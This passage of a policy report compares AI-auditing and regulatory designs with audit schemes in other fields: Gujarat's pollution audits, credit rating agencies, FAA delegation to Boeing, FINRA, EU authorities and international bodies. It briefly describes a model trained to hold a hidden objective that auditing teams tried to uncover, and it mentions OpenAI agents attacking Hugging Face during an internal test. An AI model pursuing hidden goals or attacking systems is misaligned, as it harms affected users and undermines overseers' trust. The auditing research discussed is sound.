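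An auditor can also gain more from leniency than one client's business. A reputation for leniency attracts other clients, and an auditor that has already decided what to report can save money by skipping the tests. The penalty may be smaller in practice than it is in law, because a tiny audit firm has little to lose and a government may not dare to close a big one. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms could audit the largest companies. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors agreed not to put it on trial.

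Many auditors are honest even when it costs them money. But if companies can choose their auditors, they can look for one that isn't.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, the Indian state in the inspection experiment, has required private audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year and reported their readings to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor that filed false reports could in theory lose its certificate, but the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

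Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 factories. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
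- Engineers from technical colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also took readings at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of readings for particles in smoke were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41 percent were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

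The new system reduced false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the rules and not from a better group of auditors.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts it by almost half, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

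Only the dirtiest factories cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. As in the inspection experiment, harsh penalties fell mostly on extreme polluters, so factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

Because the four changes began at the same time, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since auditors could have kept the money and carried on inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the engineers might start colluding with the auditors if the system lasted longer than two years.

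Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that officials could not choose them either. The new guidelines also require re-checks, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### Re-checking when testers disagree

An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily, but re-checks would be harder. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results, so a large gap suggests one was careless or dishonest. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models and testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about the same model.

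This weakens the threat of punishment. Suppose a re-check contradicts 50 percent of lenient audits but also 30 percent of honest ones. If the regulator re-checks a fifth of audits and fines every contradicted auditor 1,000, the extra expected cost of leniency is only

0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) × 1,000 = 40,

which is less than the 100 of repeat business. A fine above 2,500 would make honesty pay. But honest auditors would then lose more than 150 per audit on average through bad luck, and many would quit.

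The regulator could avoid this problem by testing auditors on models with known flaws. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data. Four teams are too few to prove much, but a regulator could use the same method to compare auditors. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest slipping such tests into routine work where possible, so that evaluators don't know which tasks are tests.

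Nguyen and colleagues would have auditors certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. Procedures are easier to re-check, because two auditors should agree on whether a company kept its logs or ran a promised test. But a company can follow good procedures and still build a dangerous model.

Gujarat's regulator also had strong powers and used them. In the year before the experiment, it had electricity or water cut off at about a tenth of the factories. Making audits of AI developers more honest would have less effect if no official could act on them.

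### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned bundles of home loans into securities chose the agencies that rated them and paid for the ratings. Kalkar and colleagues write that a bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to another. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so banks had a great deal to gain from a high rating.

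The commission that investigated the crisis for Congress found that one rating agency, Moody's, gave its top rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year.

The agencies also made honest mistakes, such as assuming that house prices would not fall nationwide. But two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that money affected their judgment. At one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

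While house prices rose, few borrowers defaulted, so a credit rating agency ran little risk of being caught giving lenient ratings. The largest penalties came long after the crash, when Standard & Poor's paid $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. Lenient AI audits could go unnoticed for just as long, because most dangerous models will not cause a disaster in any given year.

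In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to some securities, much as Gujarat later assigned auditors. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and borrowers still usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

### Boeing's checks on the 737 MAX

The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to check designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA can concentrate on the riskiest features. American aviation became very safe while the agency relied on this kind of delegation.

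The FAA's practice of delegating some certification work to manufacturers failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know this. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements.

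The FAA had delegated most of the certification work and relied on Boeing's account of what was new and risky, so it didn't know which part most needed its own attention. The employees who acted for the FAA also depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. In a 2016 internal survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who does this work and making it illegal for managers to interfere.

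Thomas proposes a similar system for AI, in which safety officers at each developer would sign off on tests. They would need a licence from an industry-run regulator, so an officer who approved a bad test could lose the right to do the job elsewhere. The licence would give officers a reason to resist pressure, but they would still work for the company whose model they approve. A regulator could reduce the danger from this conflict of interest by deciding for itself which tests matter most and repeating some of them.

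### Ball's competing verifiers

In Ball's 2025 proposal, a government commission would license several independent verification organisations, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one or none. If it met the chosen organisation's standards and passed a yearly audit, injured people could not sue it for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

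Ball compares AI to the telephone. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and without similar protection a developer might be liable for almost anything people do with its models. Ball acknowledges that many industries with this kind of protection are also heavily regulated. The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could still have faced a lawsuit over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

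A developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one, as Gujarat's factories did. To guard against this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent verifier's licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. That risk should deter developers from choosing a lax verifier, but only if revocation is likely enough. For example, if a lax verifier saved a developer 20 units a year and the legal protection was worth 500, the developer would still choose it as long as the yearly chance of revocation was below 4 percent. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a verifier that had certified four of the six leading developers.

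Ball also suggests weaker versions of the protection. One would apply only to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million. It would still allow lawsuits over the largest disasters, where developers are least able to pay, but block them for moderate harms, where courts work best. Under another version, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but a claimant could prove otherwise. This version seems safer, because a poor audit would not end the case.

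### Taking the choice away from developers

Kalkar and colleagues would have developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose managers would choose and pay the verifiers. Verifiers would bid for each job with a written test plan, and the managers would compare prices only among competent bidders. They would pay the verifier for finishing the agreed work, whatever the result. A separate body would re-check some audits, at random and after complaints, and could bar careless verifiers from new work.

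Two of their other rules address problems seen with financial auditors and AI developers. Verifiers could not sell advice to the companies they assess, so they would have less business to lose by being strict. Verifiers could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

Unlike Gujarat's scheme, the plan chooses verifiers on merit instead of at random. Choosing on merit makes sense when only a few teams can run a given test, such as whether a model helps with biological weapons, but it also lets the fund's managers favour particular verifiers. The plan is also slow, because it involves bids, approved test plans, a body to settle disputes over access, and retests, while leading developers release a new model about every two months. Several of the institutions it needs do not exist yet. Its four authors work for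 organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could benefit from a compulsory fund.

Lawmakers have started with simpler schemes, which Kalkar and colleagues summarise:

| Law or bill | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves the auditors? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, passed in 2026 | Yes, for large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody named, but auditors must be competent and financially independent |
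| California SB 813, passed in 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222, passed in 2026 | No | Department of Consumer Protection, for a pilot with up to five verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in 2026 | Yes, for the largest developers, twice a year | Commerce Department |
| Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026 | Yes, for developers of frontier models, twice a year | Mainly CAISI |

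The Connecticut law resembles the milder version of Ball's proposal, since companies can use a verifier's findings to support their defence in a civil case. The Great American AI Act draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. This might encourage more organisations to become verifiers, but it would reduce the penalty for a careless audit.

### The 31 December deadline

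The six companies that signed the White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They will also form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have a committee of independent board members review compliance by then.

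An auditor that starts in December may therefore have no company standard to check against for its first month. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. As announced, they also lack the main features of the Gujarat reform, because each company hires its own auditor and the published deadlines include no re-checks.

The choice of auditor matters a great deal under these conditions. Kalkar and colleagues note that Anthropic had already arranged in September for the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic, announced in 2025, to help clients use Anthropic's models. A firm in that position could lose much more than an audit fee if it upset the developer.

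Outside auditors can still be useful without these safeguards. They may catch mistakes that the developer's staff no longer notice, and a company that wants to fix its faults has no reason to punish auditors for reporting them. The six companies could make the audits more credible by publishing the auditors' contracts and letting CAISI repeat a random sample of their tests.

### Regulators run by the industry

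A self-regulatory organisation has a broader role than an auditor: it is an industry-funded body that both writes and enforces the rules. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates more than 3,000 American brokerages under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Similar bodies oversee futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

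Google proposed a version for AI in June 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own proposal in July and said he wanted the body to start work by the end of the year. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. In October, Daws reported that Jay Clayton, who chairs the SI Force, might allow industry leaders to set up a body of this kind. Clayton ran the SEC, which oversees FINRA, from 2017 to 2020.

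Google's plan, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, would have developers submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. Thomas, who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, says these plans leave out much of how the body would work and offers a detailed design.

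**Membership.** Thomas would start by including every company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. The government supervisor would control that threshold, because existing members could otherwise use it to keep out competitors or exempt their friends. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. The supervisor would also keep a list of approved models with downloadable weights, and companies that offered these models to customers would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards.

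FINRA has so many members that no single brokerage can dominate it. An industry-run AI regulator might begin with about six members, which know each other well and compete for the same staff.

FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Thomas would also give independent members a majority of two or three seats, and would have developers elect the industry members jointly so that no company owned a seat. New independent members would need majority support from both groups because, Thomas argues, they must have the industry's respect. But on a board of seven independent and five industry members, three industry votes could then block any independent candidate, so a strict critic of the companies might never get a seat.

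Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board's composition can guarantee its independence. They cite concerns that FINRA's public members can develop conflicts of interest and gradually lose sight of the public's priorities. They would instead divide the work so that no single board would control both the definition of safety and the test results. Organisations such as RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defends civil rights, would handle the tests.

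**Rules.** The organisation's technical staff would draft rules, and its board and the government supervisor would have to approve them. Thomas expects that members would otherwise write only the minimum the law requires. The supervisor could therefore demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the organisation's response was inadequate. This threat works only if the supervisor has enough experts to write a credible rule, so the government would still have to hire some of the scarce experts it hoped to do without.

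The government also needs real control for legal reasons. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law that empowered horse racing's regulator because the supervising agency could not change the regulator's rules. Congress gave the agency that power six weeks later. Thomas would limit such changes to subjects within the organisation's remit and let courts review them, so that a president could not use the supervisor to take control of the rules.

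**Enforcement.** The organisation's inspectors would examine how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Models that a company used only internally would also have to pass safety tests. The organisation would impose mild penalties, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and suspensions to the supervisor. Developers could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

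Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants officials to examine its rivals. But members may also learn to leave each other alone, since a developer that demands a tough inspection of a competitor can expect one in return. Such an understanding would be easy to maintain among only six members. Thomas would let the supervisor punish the organisation for failing to enforce its rules, and also act against developers directly.

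FINRA and its predecessor oversaw Bernard Madoff's brokerage for decades without discovering his fraud. The SEC also missed it, despite several detailed tips, so FINRA's record does not settle whether industry-run or government regulators enforce better.

The organisation would set its own budget, subject to the supervisor's approval, and collect most of it through the levy on computing power. Inspectors would not depend on any one developer for their pay, much as Gujarat's auditors stopped depending on individual factories. But they would still depend on the industry as a whole, because developers would help choose the board that employs them.

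Nguyen and colleagues raise two further problems that brokerage regulators do not face. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. They would have the body publish simple ratings, send each developer a confidential report, and share the details of dangerous abilities only with officials who have security clearance. They also doubt that foreign governments would trust an American body funded by American companies, and would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. Thomas would not let foreign developers vote on American rules, but that would not rule out seats for allied governments.

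Thomas accepts that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages as an industry-run body, including industry funding, higher pay and faster rulemaking, but argues that it has never given one agency all of them. This is a practical argument for an industry-run body, though some financial regulators can already set their own pay.

A voluntary version could start without an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can protect companies from competition lawsuits when they cooperate for national defence. The government could then buy AI only from developers that followed the new body's standards. A developer that did not need government contracts could still refuse to join, and making membership compulsory would require a new law.

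## Dividing authority among states, nations and international bodies

An industry-run regulator in the United States would share oversight of many models with state attorneys general, the EU AI Office and other governments. A second regulator can catch what the first one missed. After the West Virginia researchers tested Volkswagen's diesels on the road, California's air regulator ran its own tests. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the next year's cars until Volkswagen explained the results, and the company confessed. But having more regulators also leads to repeated work and disputes over who is responsible, and it sometimes lets companies choose the most lenient one.

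### When a second regulator helps

In the earlier example of 10,000 models, a test caught 80 percent of the dangerous ones and raised a false alarm for 10 percent of the safe ones. Suppose several regulators each run a test of that quality, and their errors are independent. The result depends mostly on whose approval a developer needs:

| Approval needed | Dangerous models released (of 200) | Safe models released (of 9,800) | Average gain per model |
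|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 40 | 8,820 | 4.86 |
| Both of two regulators | 8 | 7,938 | 7.15 |
| All of three regulators | about 2 | 7,144 | 6.99 |
| Either of two regulators | 72 | 9,702 | 2.57 |

A second compulsory review is worth having, but a third blocks so many safe models that it does slightly more harm than good. If either regulator can approve a model, two equally strict regulators are worse than one, because a dangerous model gets a second chance to be approved. If one is more lenient, developers will apply directly to that one.

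A second review doesn't help if both regulators make the same mistakes. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so all three laws have the gap that probably excluded the Hugging Face breach.

American banks can choose a regulator by changing their charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its existing regulators began asking harder questions about its property appraisals and riskier loans. AI developers usually have less choice, because most AI laws apply to any company that offers its model in the jurisdiction, so avoiding a law means giving up customers there. But a developer that only used a model internally could train and run it in whichever country had the lightest oversight.

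A strict regulator can also raise standards elsewhere if companies find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether European AI rules will have this effect. A developer can easily write a detailed risk report for Europe and a short one for everyone else. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice mostly apply to the model itself, and maintaining a different model for each market is expensive.

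### What rotating bank examiners found

Regulators can enforce identical rules very differently. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) studied American banks with state charters, where state and federal examiners alternate, usually every 12 months, or every 18 at smaller banks. Each examiner grades the bank from 1 (best) to 5. Whose turn it is depends on the calendar rather than the bank's condition, so the researchers could compare the grades that state and federal examiners gave the same bank.

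Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades but only 45 percent of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the grade for management, which depends most on an examiner's judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when it was federal examiners' turn to inspect them, but their lending grew no more slowly.

Strictness seemed to matter, since more banks failed in states where the gap was larger. A bank whose gap was one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to end up in severe distress. But the researchers could not assign lenient examiners to states at random, and some banks fail even in a healthy economy, so these results don't prove that the state examiners were too soft. The 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* stated that inconsistency harms regulation, but the published abstract states only that it "may".

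The gap seemed to come mainly from concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 50 percent wider, so state examiners were most lenient when banks were weakest. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave grades closer to the federal ones. The researchers found no sign that corruption or hopes of a bank job explained the leniency. New banks tended to open where state examiners were more lenient, which is consistent with banks seeking out lenient regulators.

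The study gives good reason to doubt that AI regulators sharing a rulebook will enforce it equally, especially on questions of judgement, such as whether a developer has made a convincing case that its model is safe. It is weak evidence that a national AI regulator would be stricter than a state one. Federal bank examiners could be strict partly because they cared less about jobs in any one state, but a federal AI regulator would oversee companies that matter to the whole country's stock market and to its rivalry with China. Compared with regulators elsewhere in the world, it would have a local interest in leniency, as state bank examiners did.

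The rotation also covered only banks with one of the two best grades at their last examination, and it excluded the largest banks. It therefore gives little direct evidence about how regulators treat a company that is very large or already in trouble.

### The American dispute over state laws

Under preemption, a national law overrides state or local law on the same matter. AI companies have wanted it for years, but Congress has so far refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year bar on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also stalled, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Neither proposal came with a federal safety regime to replace the state laws.

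The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two House members released in June 2026, would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In return, developers would face federal audits and reporting duties. State attorneys general could still seek penalties, but the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) explains.

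It is not even clear which state laws the draft would override. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the two sponsors, said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data. The Washington Examiner listed the Illinois audit law among those that would survive. But that law regulates the companies that build the largest models, so the draft's bar on state rules about AI development could easily cover it.

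DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the Act's sponsors argued AI's risks "don't stop at state lines", because companies build a model in one state and people use it in all fifty. A developer cannot sensibly train fifty versions of a model, so it has to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Californians, about an eighth of the US population, may then decide how a model works for everyone else.

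Opponents came from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", and the leaders of unions for teachers and flight attendants rejected the draft outright. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Under a ceiling, states cannot add protection if the national rule turns out to be weak, so everyone has to wait for Congress. Barring state rules about development would also keep states from regulating the stage at which a model acquires its dangerous abilities.

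State AI laws have been fairly mild so far. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had passed. Companies can often handle the differences among these laws easily. For example, a company that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's ordinary 15-day deadline. The case for preemption would be much stronger if one state required something that another prohibited.

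The mildness of the state laws also weakens the claim that states are running useful experiments. If three states copy one another's definitions, they are running only one experiment.

Preempting state laws can leave a gap even if the federal rules are good. Suppose a three-year bar on state laws began immediately, but the federal duties took 18 months to start, as most of those in the SAFE AI bill would. Developers would then be subject to neither the barred laws nor the federal duties for the first 18 months. Congress could avoid this by starting the bar on the day the federal duties begin.

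Car pollution law offers a compromise. California may set its own limits if the federal government grants a waiver. Other states must choose between California's limits and the national ones, so carmakers face at most two standards. The weakness is that the federal government can withdraw a waiver, as Congress did with several of California's in 2025.

The two approaches were still competing in late 2026. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws, let the government block unsafe models and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, but they had published no text (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would all leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and WilmerHale predicts a sharp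 rise in state and federal legislation (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). That makes it less likely that Congress will override state laws without setting strong federal rules, though President Trump could still veto a bill that leaves states free to regulate.

### Europe's national authorities

In the EU, the AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, including high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. Central enforcement suits frontier models, because six developers do not need a separate regulator in each of the 27 member states. But someone who builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model may have to deal with a national authority that understands employment but knows very little about the model.

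EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to choose their authorities and name a single contact point. By March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* shows that three of the eight were still awaiting final adoption at the national level.

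The list makes the delay look somewhat worse than it was, because some countries had chosen authorities that the Commission had not yet listed. In June 2026 the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu rated the choice of authorities as clear in nine member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. By September, in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) had found 72 responsible bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Two-thirds of these 30 countries had spread the work over several existing regulators. Neither count measures whether these bodies have any staff who can test an AI system.

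National authorities also have very different backgrounds. Italy's contact point is its cybersecurity agency, Latvia's is a consumer protection centre and Ireland's is a government minister. Spain has set up a special AI agency. Nine countries have given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). The bank study suggests that such differences in skill will make some authorities stricter than others, and that national authorities will be gentlest with companies that employ many local people.

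Under European privacy law, the country where a company has its main European office leads most investigations of it. For several of the largest American technology companies, that country is Ireland. Other countries' regulators often complained that Ireland was slow and lenient. In 2023 Ireland's regulator proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, but a board of all the national regulators overruled it, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion. The AI Act also has a board, but Marcelin describes its role as advice and coordination.

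In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving more supervision to Brussels. The AI Office would supervise AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large online platforms and search engines. One regulator could then examine both a chatbot and the model behind it. But a mistake by the AI Office would affect all 27 EU countries at once, and there would be fewer national officials who could notice it.

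### Three kinds of international body

**Shared testing** requires the least from governments. Testing institutes from the United States, Britain, the EU and several other places already cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a first exercise in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results, which matters if one country is going to rely on another's tests. But the network can't make a developer hand over a model or act on a bad result, and China is not a member.

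*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes certifying countries instead of companies. An international organisation would set minimum standards for oversight and check whether each country's regulator met them. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop selling those countries advanced chips. Each government could keep its own type of regulator, and the international body would not need to visit every developer.

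Aviation already works somewhat like this. In 2021 the FAA judged that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. The restriction worked because the airlines needed the American market. A similar restriction would be much less effective against the United States, since a country that refused American AI would lose access to most of the best models. The proposal also excludes military AI.

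**Inspection** modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would be the most far-reaching option. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites, count the uranium and plutonium, and compare the totals with the government's declarations. An AI agency could count chips instead. If a chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide.

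The comparison with nuclear material fails after training because a trained model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A stolen model fits on a few disks, and a thief needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. The IAEA also struggled to detect activity at sites that governments didn't declare. Its inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s while a secret weapons programme went on elsewhere, and they discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider rights of access, but each country had to agree to them.

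The five recognised nuclear powers also do not have to open their weapons programmes to the agency. An AI treaty with a similar exemption for the United States and China would exclude nearly all frontier development.

### The initiatives of 2026

Several governments want something stronger than the testing network. Finland and Norway have begun an initiative for an international body to monitor AI. The body's usefulness would depend heavily on whether it could enter developers' offices and data centres or only collect the information governments chose to send.

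Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, which campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to support in November, according to Uuk. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators have compared risks and reviewed one another's rules since 2009. That board cannot force countries to act, but it gives officials from rival countries a regular place to talk. Such a place would be useful after an incident like the Hugging Face breach, where the attacker, victim and affected users may be in different countries.

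Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses, according to the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain plans to pursue the compact while chairing the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is a large advantage over the testing network, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. Disclosure seems the most promising part, because governments could start exchanging incident reports without first agreeing on which models are too dangerous.

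The United States is the main obstacle to a global agreement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that the EU had failed to win Trump over by November 2026, but hoped that the midterm results would make an agreement more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw working with Congress as a possible way forward, though a slow one.

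Congress can do little here by itself. The president negotiates treaties, and the Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve one. Democrats had won 55 of the Senate's 100 seats by WilmerHale's count, so they would need Republican votes and a willing president. Congress could still require American developers to report incidents to foreign governments, or pay for CAISI to take part in joint tests.

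### Why secret tests are hard to share

Under mutual recognition, one country's regulator accepts another's tests instead of repeating them. If a full review takes 30 person-weeks, as estimated earlier, reviewing 24 models a year requires about 15 evaluators. If ten countries each repeated every review, they would need 150, and there may not be that many good evaluators. If five governments reviewed a model one after another, taking 30 days each, they would delay it by five months, which might be longer than it would stay at the frontier.

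A regulator can rely on a foreign test only if it knows what the test measured and how often it fails. The American framework makes this very difficult because the NSA can keep both its threshold and its results from developers, who may then have nothing to show a regulator in Brussels or London. The framework is also voluntary and produces no formal approval for another country to recognise. European officials may also wonder whether the NSA, which breaks into foreign computers, would tell them about every flaw it found.

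Regulators can lose trust in each other even after working together for decades. European officials had relied on much of the FAA's work on American aircraft. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China, the EU and many other countries grounded the plane before the United States did. European regulators insisted on their own review and let the plane fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA. The second review delayed airlines, but few people in Europe would have accepted the FAA's approval alone.

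The June order against Anthropic's models applied to all foreign nationals, so a similar order could also shut out foreign testers. A country that relied on access to American models for its safety tests would then lose it just when the American government thought the models were most dangerous.

Governments could share much about their testing without publishing the test questions. They could agree on which abilities to measure, give each other's cleared staff the full results, and report their tests' error rates on models with known flaws. If the British and American institutes each tested the same 20 flawed models and caught mostly the same ones, each would have some reason to trust the other's results, but they would also learn that their tests miss the same kinds of flaws.

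## Timing: the costs of acting early and of waiting

Governments could spend years agreeing on common tests while developers keep releasing models. In the meantime, each government has to decide whether to regulate now with the tests it has or wait until it knows more.

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and companies depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Some doctors warned of the danger in 1925, but they had little evidence about what small amounts did to people over many years. By the 1970s the evidence was much better, but refiners and carmakers had designed their products around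 lead. The United States did not finish removing it from fuel for ordinary cars until 1996.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended technologies and policies that are easy to correct after a mistake. By that standard, keeping a model on the developer's servers is better than publishing its weights.

### What waiting is worth

Someone who has not yet taken an irreversible step can still decide against it after learning more. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the basic theory in 1974.

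Suppose a new AI service would bring benefits of 10 a year for 20 years. There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does 50 of damage a year. After one year, everybody will know whether it is harmful. Ignoring interest, the expected value of each choice is:

| | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The service can be withdrawn | 176 | 171 |
| The service cannot be withdrawn | 100 | 171 |

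If the government can withdraw the service, waiting only loses a year of likely benefits. If it can't, launching now risks 20 years of damage, so waiting is much better.

Opponents of early regulation argue that a government that waits can still write a better rule later, whereas rules are hard to remove once companies have adapted to them. But waiting keeps the government's choices open only if it can undo any harm done in the meantime. That is possible when an AI agent exposes people's data, because the government can compensate them, but not when an engineered pathogen kills people.

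The example also assumes that a year is enough to discover the harm even if nobody uses the service. If the harm appears only when people use the service, the government learns nothing by waiting, and an irreversible launch would be worth 95 next year instead of 100 now. Two economic models of AI differ mainly on this assumption.

### When slower adoption is better

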